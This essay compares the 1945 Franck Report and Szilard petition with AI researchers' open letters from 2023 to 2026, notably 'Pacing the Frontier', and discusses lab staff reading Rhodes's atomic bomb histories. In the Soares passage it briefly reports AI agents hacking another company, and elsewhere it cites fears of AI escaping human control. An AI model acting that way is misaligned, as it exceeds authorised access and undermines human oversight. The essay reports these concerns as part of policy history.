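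Years later Rabinowitch told the television programme *NBC White Paper* that he had wanted to save the world "by education", and that Szilard had wanted to save it "by conspiracy". By conspiracy he meant Szilard's habit of finding the few people who could decide a matter and approaching them privately. Szilard had done this with Einstein's letter in 1939, with the colleague from Kansas City and with the sealed envelope for the president. Before the war he had pressed other physicists to keep their results secret, and in 1945 he wanted to keep the bomb itself secret for a time, hoping to slow an arms race. Rabinowitch thought that no small group could keep such a secret or manage its consequences, and that the public therefore had to understand the bomb well enough to demand a sensible policy.

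The contrast is a little unfair to both men, because Szilard helped lead the public campaign against the May–Johnson bill, and Rabinowitch had tried the private route when he wrote the Franck Report for one reader, the secretary of war. Education also had a weakness, since it depended on an audience. After the Atomic Energy Act passed, the public lost interest, most of the scientists went back to research and teaching, and their influence in Washington, as von Hippel says, quickly faded.

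## How AI warning statements compare with those of 1945

The Chicago scientists wrote the Franck Report and the Szilard petition for a handful of officials, and secrecy rules kept both from the public until after the war. AI researchers post their warnings on websites, which is closer to Rabinowitch's method than to Szilard's. But none of the six prominent statements that AI researchers and their allies issued between March 2023 and July 2026 mentions the Franck Report, the Szilard petition or the people behind them.

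### Three early statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No major lab stopped. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) likened the letter to one in which an international group of researchers asked colleagues to suspend risky genetics work. That comparison fits better than one with 1945, because the geneticists and the signers of the pause letter wanted researchers to stop doing something, whereas the Chicago scientists had nearly finished their work and wanted a say in what the government did with it.

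In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it. They used nuclear war to indicate the size of the danger, without comparing themselves to the people who built the bomb. They also didn't ask anyone in particular to act, which made the statement easy for executives to sign.

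The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 was much smaller. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Of the six AI statements, this one arose in circumstances most like Szilard's, since he could not tell even Einstein what worried him. But Szilard was bound by wartime secrecy, while the AI employees were bound by contracts that their companies could choose not to enforce.

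### A ban with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported it. More than 15,000 people had signed by that evening, and the Center for AI Safety later put the total above 50,000. The signers included Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon (O'Brien 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed.

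The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists and the public approve. One signer, writing in Asia Times, described it as "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023, but "unequivocal" is too strong for a ban with conditions. The statement is conditional dissent, and it resembles the Franck Report more than any other AI statement does. The Franck committee wanted the approval of the United Nations and of American public opinion before the United States used the bomb on Japan. Nobody could have met either set of conditions quickly, so both groups were opposed in practice but not in principle. Neither group explained who would decide that the public had agreed.

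People also tend to leave out the conditions when they retell these statements, as Kirstein found with the Franck Report. The headline on O'Brien's story described the signers as calling for a ban on superintelligence "before it destroys the world" but omitted the conditions for lifting the ban.

Franck's committee claimed attention because its seven members had secret knowledge. Most of the 50,000 people who signed in 2025, including a prince, had no inside knowledge of AI. But the signers had made public consent one of their conditions, and a long list of non-experts is useful evidence about consent, though it would not support a technical claim in the same way.

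### Employees of rival companies

In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models, employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They called on the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people autonomously without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Decoder, a technology news site, counted nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google at the start. The open letter had nearly a thousand signers when TechRadar published *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. More than 100 Google AI employees separately wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for similar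 limits.

Like the signers of Szilard's petition, the letter's signers had helped to build something and objected to particular ways their government might use it. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), in *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*, they wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only if employees did not know where the others stood. Signing in public was partly a way to counter that strategy.

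Szilard's petition did not circulate at Los Alamos, so the people assembling the bomb could not see who had signed in Chicago and had no easy way to add their own names. The AI employees could send a letter to staff at both companies within hours.

The letter seems to have had little effect on the Pentagon, which went on to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was working on its own Pentagon contract with the same safety guidelines that Anthropic wanted. That was at least consistent with what the signers had asked for, but it fell far short of standing together and refusing.

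### Pacing the Frontier

The largest statement by lab employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July 2026. It said that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It added that society might need "the option to buy time", but that no company or country could easily slow down alone. It asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Pacing here means holding progress to a chosen speed, which could include slowing it down.

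The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* did not want anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta, wrote that pacing was a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary, and that a crisis would be a bad time to invent it. This position is weaker than the conditional dissent of the Franck committee, which opposed an attack unless the government met its conditions. The signers opposed nothing that their companies were then doing. The closest parallel in the Franck Report is its short last part, on rationing uranium ore and inspecting its use, where the committee also asked for mechanisms that did not exist.

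The list had 1,134 signatures at launch. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, gave a total of 1,224 a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 by 2 August. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the list on launch day in *Pacing the Frontier*. That copy had 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signers, 267, were anonymous.

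The signers are a small share of the staff at very large companies. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures by its staff numbers on LinkedIn and got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind. Szilard's 70 signatures came from a laboratory with about 250 scientists. The comparison somewhat favors Szilard, because the companies' totals include sales staff and recruiters, a few of whom signed.

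The petition differs from the 1945 statements mainly in the seniority of its signers. They included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Notebookcheck also lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the petition. Anthropic then announced its support, and OpenAI wrote that at some point "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement" if progress accelerated enough.

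Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the wording far too soft, and Mowshowitz reproduces his line-by-line criticism. Soares objected that "address emerging risks" could refer to a model hacking another company, which OpenAI's agents had just done, or to machines replacing humanity, and that readers and signers would understand it differently. He compared the opening sentence, which promises a "dramatically better future", to a statement about better commutes from engineers, some of whom thought their bridge would probably collapse. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it because it allowed more people to sign.

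Szilard also softened his first draft to attract more signatories, and gained eleven at Chicago. *Pacing the Frontier* gained considerably more with its restrained wording, including the heads of research at several companies.

### Washington's answer

Some members of Congress responded to the petition within days. On 4 August Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed it in a statement from his office, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). Later that month Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which "responds directly" to the petition, according to Whitesides's office in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. Representative Lieu's office announced a bill for an AI "kill switch"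 on 23 July, too early to be a response.

The Whitesides bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, track how far AI systems can do AI research on their own. Federal evaluators could ask labs for internal figures, including how much work their systems complete without human review. Any agreement to pace AI development would need measurements like these to check its speed. The bill would not give anyone the means to slow a lab down, and it is a national measure, whereas the signers asked for an international effort.

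The signers had asked the government to build on existing work to monitor new models, but the White House told companies on 4 August that it would not publish its framework for voluntary reviews, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). In September Vice President JD Vance described AI companies as "begging the government to regulate them", a remark quoted in the headline of TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. A group of lawmakers behind some of the strictest American AI laws instead called on the labs themselves to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, in a statement published by the Office of Senator Gounardes, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*.

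By early December 2026 the US government had apparently not announced the kind of international effort the signers wanted. The petition had still done better than Szilard's, which a War Department assistant filed away. Its progress looks more like that of the scientists' movement in autumn 1945, when a public campaign found sponsors in Congress and a bill followed within months.

### The statements side by side

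| | Franck Report, June 1945 | Szilard petition, final version, July 1945 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | Seven Chicago scientists | Szilard and 69 others at Chicago | More than 50,000 researchers, public figures and members of the public | Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees | More than 1,300 frontier-lab employees, including Anthropic's chief executive |
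| Addressee | Secretary of War Stimson | President Truman | Nobody named | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | The US government |
| Secret or public | Secret | Secret | Public | Public | Public, with some anonymous signers |
| Request | Demonstrate the bomb before any use on Japan, and seek international control | Hold back the bomb and publish detailed surrender terms | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Keep refusing two military uses of AI models | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI |
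| Conditional or absolute | Conditional on a demonstration and on approval at home and abroad | Conditional: use possible if Japan refused known terms | Conditional: prohibition until scientists agree on safety and the public consents | Absolute for mass surveillance; for autonomous killing, only without human oversight | Neither: no opposition to current work, only a request to prepare |
| Signers' leverage | Expertise and secret knowledge, with the bomb almost ready | Expertise and moral standing, with the bomb ready | Numbers and political breadth | Labour that both companies need | Senior positions, inside knowledge and the support of Anthropic and OpenAI |
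| Outcome | The scientific panel saw no acceptable alternative to military use | Truman did not see it before Hiroshima | No prohibition | The Pentagon penalised Anthropic, and OpenAI sought its own contract | A House bill on monitoring, but apparently no international effort by December 2026 |

AI employees have more leverage than the physicists had, but they have barely used it. If all the physicists had resigned in July 1945, the army would still have had its bombs, whereas AI labs still need their researchers to train the next model. None of the three recent statements includes a threat to stop work. The February letter comes closest, because its public show of solidarity between workers at two companies hints that they might act together.

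### Who supplied the parallel

*Pacing the Frontier* offers the best test of whether signers have the atomic scientists in mind, because they could add comments explaining why they signed. Of the 70 comments in the launch-day copy, three contain nuclear comparisons, and none names Szilard, Franck, Oppenheimer or any document from 1945.

Leo Gao of OpenAI likened the point at which AI improves itself to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". Will Yager of Anthropic wrote that AI, like splitting the atom, could bring great benefit and great risk. Both compared the technologies. Only Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, mentioned the people of the Manhattan Project, and he cited them as an example to avoid. He wrote that they had thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway, and he feared that competition with China would push AI developers into similar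 risks. The worry was actually about nitrogen, and the physicists had calculated before the test that the air would not burn.

Other signers drew comparisons to seat belts, electricity and the treaty that protected the ozone layer. About a dozen described AI development as a race. The Franck Report used the same word about atomic weapons, but the signers could have thought of it without reading the report.

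Some of the comments make the claims behind the atomic-scientist self-image without mentioning atomic scientists. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that many politicians still suspected that the labs' claims were marketing, while people inside were debating whether AI would advance beyond human control in two years or four. The Franck committee spoke out for a similar reason, that a few people knew of a danger and the rest did not. Swante Scholz, a Google employee, worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. His comment expresses something like the physicists' guilt, although he was writing before any catastrophe and the best-known expressions of their guilt came after Hiroshima.

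In August 2026 Michael Posner, a professor of ethics and finance at New York University, made the comparison that the signers had not, writing that AI engineers were raising alarms "just as the Manhattan Project scientists did eight decades ago". However, he began with the 1939 letter to Roosevelt rather than the documents of 1945. Fortune (2026) reported in its story on the petition that some experts favoured an agreement like those on nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. Those experts were comparing institutions, so a reader could accept their proposal without any view of the scientists.

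There is no documented borrowing from 1945 in these six statements. The signers may still know the history. Amodei, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, identified with Szilard in an interview the same year. Petitioners who need Washington's help also have an obvious reason not to mention scientists who tried and failed to stop Washington from doing something. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei took his image for people trying to rouse a slow government from *The Lord of the Rings* rather than from 1945. In the scene he chose, two hobbits plead with the tree-like Treebeard to defend his forest.

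### The Bulletin and the nuclear campaigners

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which first printed the 1945 Franck Report, now covers AI as well. In January 2026 it set the Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, citing AI along with nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats. The *Bulletin* considers AI dangerous partly because it can make the other threats worse, while many signers of the AI statements fear that AI itself could escape human control.

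In July 2026, the same month as *Pacing the Frontier*, the Rome Declaration also brought nuclear campaigners and lab staff together. Three months earlier, a meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, had tested whether frontier labs could work with governments and weapons experts to agree on restraint in advance. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), there is much less room for restraint once nuclear planners have adopted an AI model or its developers have released it. For a similar reason, the Franck committee wanted to settle policy before the first bomb was dropped.

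Here the organisers named a historical model, choosing Asilomar because geneticists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. AI researchers had already met there in 2017 to draw up principles for their field. The geneticists' example may be more attractive than the Manhattan Project to scientists who want to govern themselves, since the 1975 meeting led to rules that laboratories followed, while the Chicago scientists were overruled. Still, it is a little surprising that an arms control group chose it.

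### When the employer endorses the petition

General Groves kept Szilard's petition on his desk for a week while the army prepared to bomb Hiroshima. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, most of whose signers worked at one of the two companies. This difference is a reason to give the newer statement more weight in some ways and less in others.

The endorsements make the signers' claims about conditions inside the labs more credible. In 1945 an official who disliked the Franck Report could point out that Compton and Oppenheimer disagreed with it. The CERN Courier describes those two as mediators between their colleagues and the politicians, a role that would have let them soften their colleagues' message as well as pass it on. In 2026 the equivalents of Compton and Oppenheimer signed the petition. A politician who doubts that AI companies are close to automating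 their own research can't cite the companies' scientific leaders for support.

Nobody could have suspected Szilard of warning about the bomb in order to sell it, but AI warnings can also be good for business. A company that says its models may soon build their successors is both warning the public and impressing its investors. The anonymous Anthropic employee who complained that outsiders took such talk for marketing had identified a real disadvantage of having an employer who gives the same warning.

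The *Pacing the Frontier* petition is a weak check on the companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), though it isn't clear which words he meant. The signers addressed their request to the government, asked nothing of their employers, and explained the race by competitive pressure, as the companies do. The staff behind the "right to warn" letter wanted their companies to give something up, and those behind "We Will Not Be Divided" wanted theirs to refuse a powerful customer. More than 1,000 Amazon employees, who had less access than the petition's signers but more independence, went further in late 2025. They accused their own company of an approach to AI that would do "staggering damage to democracy", as Paoli (2025) reported in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees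 sign open letter warning the company’s AI*.

The petition also appeared in the same week as three statements of company policy, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists before it: a letter in favour of open models, which the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia promoted and OpenAI and Google signed; a call from Amodei for mandatory safety testing; and Mark Zuckerberg's case for giving everyone "personal superintelligence". An official reading all four could reasonably have seen the petition as one more thing the industry wanted from Washington.

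Still, the signers were not simply speaking for their employers. Fewer than one in ten of Anthropic's staff signed, so signing can't have been compulsory, and the 267 people who withheld their names evidently saw some risk in it. Some of the comments are also much harsher than the text. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want "an indefinite ban on AI development". Both were dissenting in a way Szilard would have recognised, in a space the organisers had set aside for personal opinions.

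An endorsement also gives outsiders a standard for judging a company. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went beyond the petition's request for future tools and said that developers had to slow the improvement of their models' capabilities. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other major developers supported Amodei, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Critics can now compare Anthropic's actions with what its chief executive has said is necessary, which nobody could have done with Groves in 1945.

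The closest thing to *Pacing the Frontier* in 1945 would have been a Szilard petition signed by Compton and Oppenheimer and forwarded by Groves with a supporting note. Truman would probably have read it. But to get those signatures, Szilard would have had to replace his request to hold back the bomb with a request for a study of how to hold back future bombs. An employee who thinks the danger lies in the labs' current work has to say so elsewhere. Jacob Coxon, who is on the July list of signatories, said so when he resigned six weeks later (Philbrick 2026).

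## Why lab staff read Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb

Reporters who visit AI companies keep hearing about *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), by the American writer Richard Rhodes, although none of the lab employees who commented on *Pacing the Frontier* named Szilard. The book runs to about 900 pages, won a Pulitzer Prize, and had devoted readers long before the AI boom. In *Beyond Oppenheimer*, a column for science fiction fans, Brown (2023) called it one of his favourite books and one of the non-fiction works that had influenced his thinking.

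### What Rhodes put in the book

Rhodes opens with Szilard in London in September 1933. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, had just dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard, who had fled Nazi Germany a few months earlier, read this in the newspaper and was annoyed. As he crossed a street in Bloomsbury, he realised that if some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction would keep growing on its own. He didn't know which element would do this, and chemists in Berlin would not split uranium for another five years. He patented the idea anyway, and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

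Rhodes goes back to the beginnings of nuclear physics and takes hundreds of pages to reach the Manhattan Project. He follows Rutherford, Bohr, Fermi and their colleagues from one experiment to the next, with detours into the gas attacks of the First World War and the persecution that drove Jewish physicists out of Europe. Near the end he quotes survivors of the bombings at length. Milam (2026), in *Book Review*, found it impossible to imagine what they describe, particularly as today's bombs are far more numerous and powerful.

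Rhodes takes his main political idea from Niels Bohr. When Bohr reached Los Alamos at the end of 1943, he wanted to know whether the bomb would be big enough to make large wars pointless. He reasoned that no country could defend itself against such a weapon or keep it to itself for long. Each would therefore need to know what its rivals were building, and could find out only if all of them opened their laboratories and factories to one another. Bohr hoped the danger would give governments a reason to accept openness they would never have accepted otherwise. He also thought the United States and Britain had to approach Stalin before they had a finished bomb, because an offer made afterwards would look like a threat. Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea in September 1944 and ordered inquiries to make sure Bohr was not leaking secrets to the Russians.

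A reader at a frontier lab could recognise much of the story Rhodes tells. A scientist sees that something is possible years before the authorities take it seriously, a small group of brilliant people make it real, and one of them works out what it means for the world but can't get the politicians to listen.

### How many people at the labs have read it?

In the summer of 2023, around the release of the film *Oppenheimer*, Kevin Roose of The New York Times spent time at Anthropic and reported that Rhodes's book was popular with the staff, some of whom compared themselves to Oppenheimer. Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic that a generation of AI researchers treated the book like a Bible, and Wired has called it a doomsday bible.

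Amodei recommends the book himself. When he appeared on a New York Times podcast in 2024, it came first in his list of recommendations, ahead of the science fiction series *The Expanse*, according to the notes to The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*

The most concrete evidence comes from The Information's *Visiting Anthropic's Favorite Atomic Author* (2026), for which the reporter Cory Weinberg visited Rhodes, then 89, at his home in Seattle. Anthropic's employee book club had ordered 100 copies of the book, and Rhodes travelled to San Francisco in late 2025 to speak to its members. Weinberg described the book as essential reading for Anthropic's employees and one of Amodei's favourites. Szilard is the hero of its first scene, so Amodei's identification with him looks less surprising.

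Together, these reports make it very likely that the book is well known at Anthropic and that its chief executive admires it. They don't show how many people have read it. No one seems to have surveyed lab staff about it, and the reporters were relying on what they saw and what employees told them. Trask's figures for *Pacing the Frontier* imply that Anthropic had about 5,400 employees by the summer of 2026, so 100 copies would be roughly one for every 54 people. The company was smaller in 2025, and people can buy their own copies, but book club members are volunteers and may not be typical of the staff. Journalists writing about doom also have a reason to notice a book about the bomb and pass over other books on the shelf.

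The evidence is thinner for the other labs. An anonymous post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, described the book as popular reading of the past couple of years, "especially after" Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicted a new Manhattan Project. According to that post, *Notes on Dark Sun*, some people came to Rhodes because they had already come across the comparison. The book may have created the atomic-scientist self-image, or it may equally have given detail, characters and a plot to people who already had it.

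### What some of its readers concluded

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who later joined OpenAI, read the book on holiday in 2023 and published his lessons in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*. Much of what struck him was about management. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, almost 1 percent of a year's American economic output, and employed more than 100,000 people. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent it 15,000 tons of silver for the electromagnets that separated uranium. Barak attributes most of the expense to haste. When the project's leaders had three possible methods, they pursued all three at once, and they chose saving time over saving money.

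Barak generalizes from this that the cost of a new technology falls exponentially over the years, taking the technology from impossible to inevitable. Once they heard about fission, physicists in Germany, France, Russia, Japan, Britain and the United States all saw that a bomb might be possible. Barak thinks that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have arrived several years later, probably in several countries at about the same time. He expects the same of AI, so he doubts that a pause would make much difference in the long run.

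The history supports part of this rule. Many people had the idea, and later programmes were much cheaper. But Germany had the idea in 1939 and never built the bomb. The later programmes also started with the knowledge that a bomb would work, and the Soviet one had stolen designs. The steep fall in cost came partly from the first project's success, so it is weaker evidence of what would have happened if nobody had gone first.

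Milam read the same 900 pages and drew nearly the opposite warning. He thinks it is dangerous to take the power of science for granted, and even worse to treat it as "a fait accompli". Barak's view is closer to this than it first appears, because he separates the existence of a technology from its use. He writes that the world did not have to end up with thousands of thermonuclear missiles ready to launch. He adds that it was not certain that only nine countries would have nuclear weapons 75 years after Hiroshima, or that none of them would have used one in war again.

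Barak also used Rhodes to argue against an idea popular among people who worry about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, likes to say that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Barak thinks this fetishizes intelligence. Oppenheimer succeeded at Los Alamos partly because he looked after people, for example by setting aside weekly time for Edward Teller, and the men who did the most damage in the 1940s were not the cleverest. A lab researcher who took this from the book would be more sceptical that a few hundred brilliant people in San Francisco will decide the future.

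Barak doubts the analogy mainly because the physicists knew what they were making. They could estimate the size of a bomb with pen and paper, whereas nobody can say with much confidence what AI systems will be able to do several years from now. He is right about the contrast but makes the physicists sound more accurate than they were. In their 1940 memorandum, Frisch and Peierls thought that about a pound of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. The true figure for a bare sphere is more than a hundred pounds. They knew from theory that a bomb was possible and roughly why, and AI researchers have no comparable theory of superintelligence.

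*Are You Really in a Race?*, a 2022 essay by Haydn Belfield, who studied catastrophic risks at Cambridge, covers some of the same history and uses Szilard as a cautionary example. Szilard and his friends feared a German bomb, but the German authorities decided against a full-scale programme in 1942, and the Americans kept racing for three more years without a rival. Belfield advised people in AI to find out whether they have a rival before they start racing, and to be wary when somebody tells them the subject is too secret to discuss. However, the Allies only got good evidence about the German programme in late 1944, when the factories were already running. Tallarita drew on Rhodes for a list of the reasons the physicists gave for building the bomb.

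### A history told through discoverers

These readers disagree about pauses and races, but almost all of them discuss physicists. Rhodes encourages this by following the people who make the discoveries. The reader therefore learns each fact as somebody discovers it, and large events seem to depend on what one person notices and whom he tells.

In 1940, Fermi found that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to work in a reactor. Szilard wanted him to keep the result secret, and Fermi thought this was absurd but gave in. In Germany, Walther Bothe made a similar measurement with impure graphite and got a discouraging result. The German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce and came from a single plant in Norway. Some historians think Szilard's secrecy did much less to keep the bomb from Hitler than this story suggests, since German officials had evidence that purer graphite would work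 and seem to have balked at the expense. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have needed an industrial effort that its leaders had decided not to make.

Accounts of the bomb centred on physicists long before Rhodes wrote his. A few days after the bombings, the US government released an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth, which credited the work to "an extraordinary galaxy of scientific stars" at Los Alamos. The historian Jimena Canales writes in The Atlantic that the book became a bestseller despite its dull prose and appeared in more than three dozen languages. Secrecy was a major reason for its emphasis on physics. Smyth could write freely about much of the basic physics because it was already public, but he had to leave out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering that another country would have needed to build a bomb.

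More than 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending went to the plants at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, in Washington State, which made plutonium. Los Alamos accounted for about 4 percent. Rhodes describes the plants, the army and the contractors, and Barak learned about the silver and the copper from him. But few people finish the book wanting to be the Du Pont engineer who built the reactors at Hanford. If AI is like the bomb in this way, its pace depends heavily on chip factories, power stations and the people who pay for them, and a researcher who thinks in terms of Szilard and Fermi could easily underrate them.

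Rhodes's physicists also lose control of events as the book goes on. Szilard helps start the bomb project in 1939 but can't prevent the bomb's use in 1945, and Bohr meets Roosevelt and Churchill but persuades neither. In *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly*, a writer who works on AI governance understands why developers enjoy the long account of doing science and thinking about its consequences, but finds the last few chapters, in which scientists and politicians begin to grapple with what the weapon means for world politics, the most powerful. Reading mainly for the laboratory scenes will leave someone with a higher opinion of scientists' power than reading mainly for the ending.

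Another difficulty comes from a commenter on Barak's post, who thought that peace since 1945 had depended two or three times on luck and on the courage and good sense of individuals. The best-known examples are two Soviet officers. Vasily Arkhipov refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Stanislav Petrov decided in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. So individuals may well matter as much as Rhodes's readers suppose, but they need not be the inventors.

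### Rhodes on AI

Interviewers from the technology world tend to have the comparison with AI in mind before they speak to Rhodes. The notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb* list the similarities between AI and the Manhattan Project first among the topics, and describe both as the development of a "potentially apocalyptic technology" in an uncertain arms race.

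Rhodes is less alarmed about AI than many of his new readers. He told The Information that he was first struck by the "moral panic" around AI, the feeling that it will destroy the world. He thinks every new technology has provoked this feeling. When people in seventeenth-century Britain began burning coal, preachers called it the devil's excrement, and the first cars also set off protests. He thinks every technology has a dark side and a bright side, and that "we slowly surround it with social, legal, moral, cultural controls". He gave Anthropic's book club a version of this view. He is also writing a comic novel in which robots take over the world and the only people left are children, who are much brighter than the robots.

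This is a little odd coming from the man who collected the testimony from Hiroshima. His pattern fits nuclear weapons fairly well after 1945, when governments gradually built up treaties, inspections and a habit of not using them. But it fits the beginning badly, because the United States destroyed a city three weeks after the first test, before there were any controls. The important word in his account is "slowly", because coal and cars spread over decades, while the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* worried that AI would improve too fast for anyone to develop controls around it. Rhodes knows a great deal about how societies have absorbed new machines, but he can't tell from that how quickly the next one will arrive.

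Still, Rhodes thinks first of coal when he considers AI. That is awkward for anyone who treats his book as an authority, and Amodei recognises himself in the story it tells.

### The case for reading "Dark Sun"

Several readers think lab staff should instead read *Dark Sun* (1995), Rhodes's sequel about the hydrogen bomb. It begins with the Soviet programme and the spies who passed it information, including Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who gave it the design of the plutonium bomb. The Soviets tested a close copy in August 1949. Rhodes then covers the American decision to build a far larger weapon, the first test in 1952, which was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the 1954 security hearing that ended Oppenheimer's career as a government adviser.

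*Notes on Dark Sun* gives four reasons why the development of the hydrogen bomb is closer to AI today than that of the first atomic bomb. American scientists have already created a powerful technology with both civilian and military uses, and are now scaling it up. The United States is racing a communist rival because each fears that the other will gain an advantage. Secrets about how to build the technology are valuable, and some are leaking from the leading labs. Finally, computing power is a major bottleneck, as it was for the physicists who needed some of the first electronic computers to work out whether a hydrogen bomb would burn.

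The parallel of scaling up is the weakest of these. Nobody got a hydrogen bomb by making an atomic bomb bigger. Teller's original design would not have worked, and the project was stuck until he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different one in 1951. The parallel with espionage is much better. Espionage is a concern of the second volume, and although Amodei's favourite book is the first, he has behaved for years as if he believed the parallel. According to The Information, he wrote early memos at OpenAI on computers with no internet connection to prevent hacking, worried that he might be kidnapped in China, and now worries about the security of the data centres that hold Anthropic's chips.

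Barak went on to read *Dark Sun* because the first book had left him unable to understand why anyone would want a hydrogen bomb. He wrote that after reading what one atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, the last thing anyone would ask is how to make one a hundred or a thousand times more powerful. He already suspected that secrecy had made matters worse, because it let officials who wanted an all-out hydrogen bomb programme cite inflated estimates of Soviet capabilities.

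*Dark Sun* also covers a kind of decision that the first book does not. In October 1949 the government asked a committee of scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The physicists of 1945 had argued about how to use a weapon that was almost finished, but these advisers could still recommend that nobody build one, and they did. In a separate opinion, Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. Teller and Ernest Lawrence lobbied hard for the bomb, and in January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead. This is a closer precedent than the Franck Report for an AI researcher who wonders whether to train a more dangerous system. It is also less flattering, because famous physicists campaigned for the bigger bomb and Oppenheimer, its most famous opponent, later lost his security clearance.

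*Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly* covers Rhodes's 2007 history of the later arms race, and recommends *Dark Sun* to people who work on policy even more strongly than *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Walker opens his long interview, *Richard Rhodes — The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, with a scene from *Arsenals of Folly*, the 1986 summit in Reykjavik where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate nuclear weapons. They failed because Reagan would not confine research on missile defence to the laboratory. The decision was up to the two politicians, but scientists had told Reagan that the technology might work.

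## What people mean by an "Oppenheimer moment"

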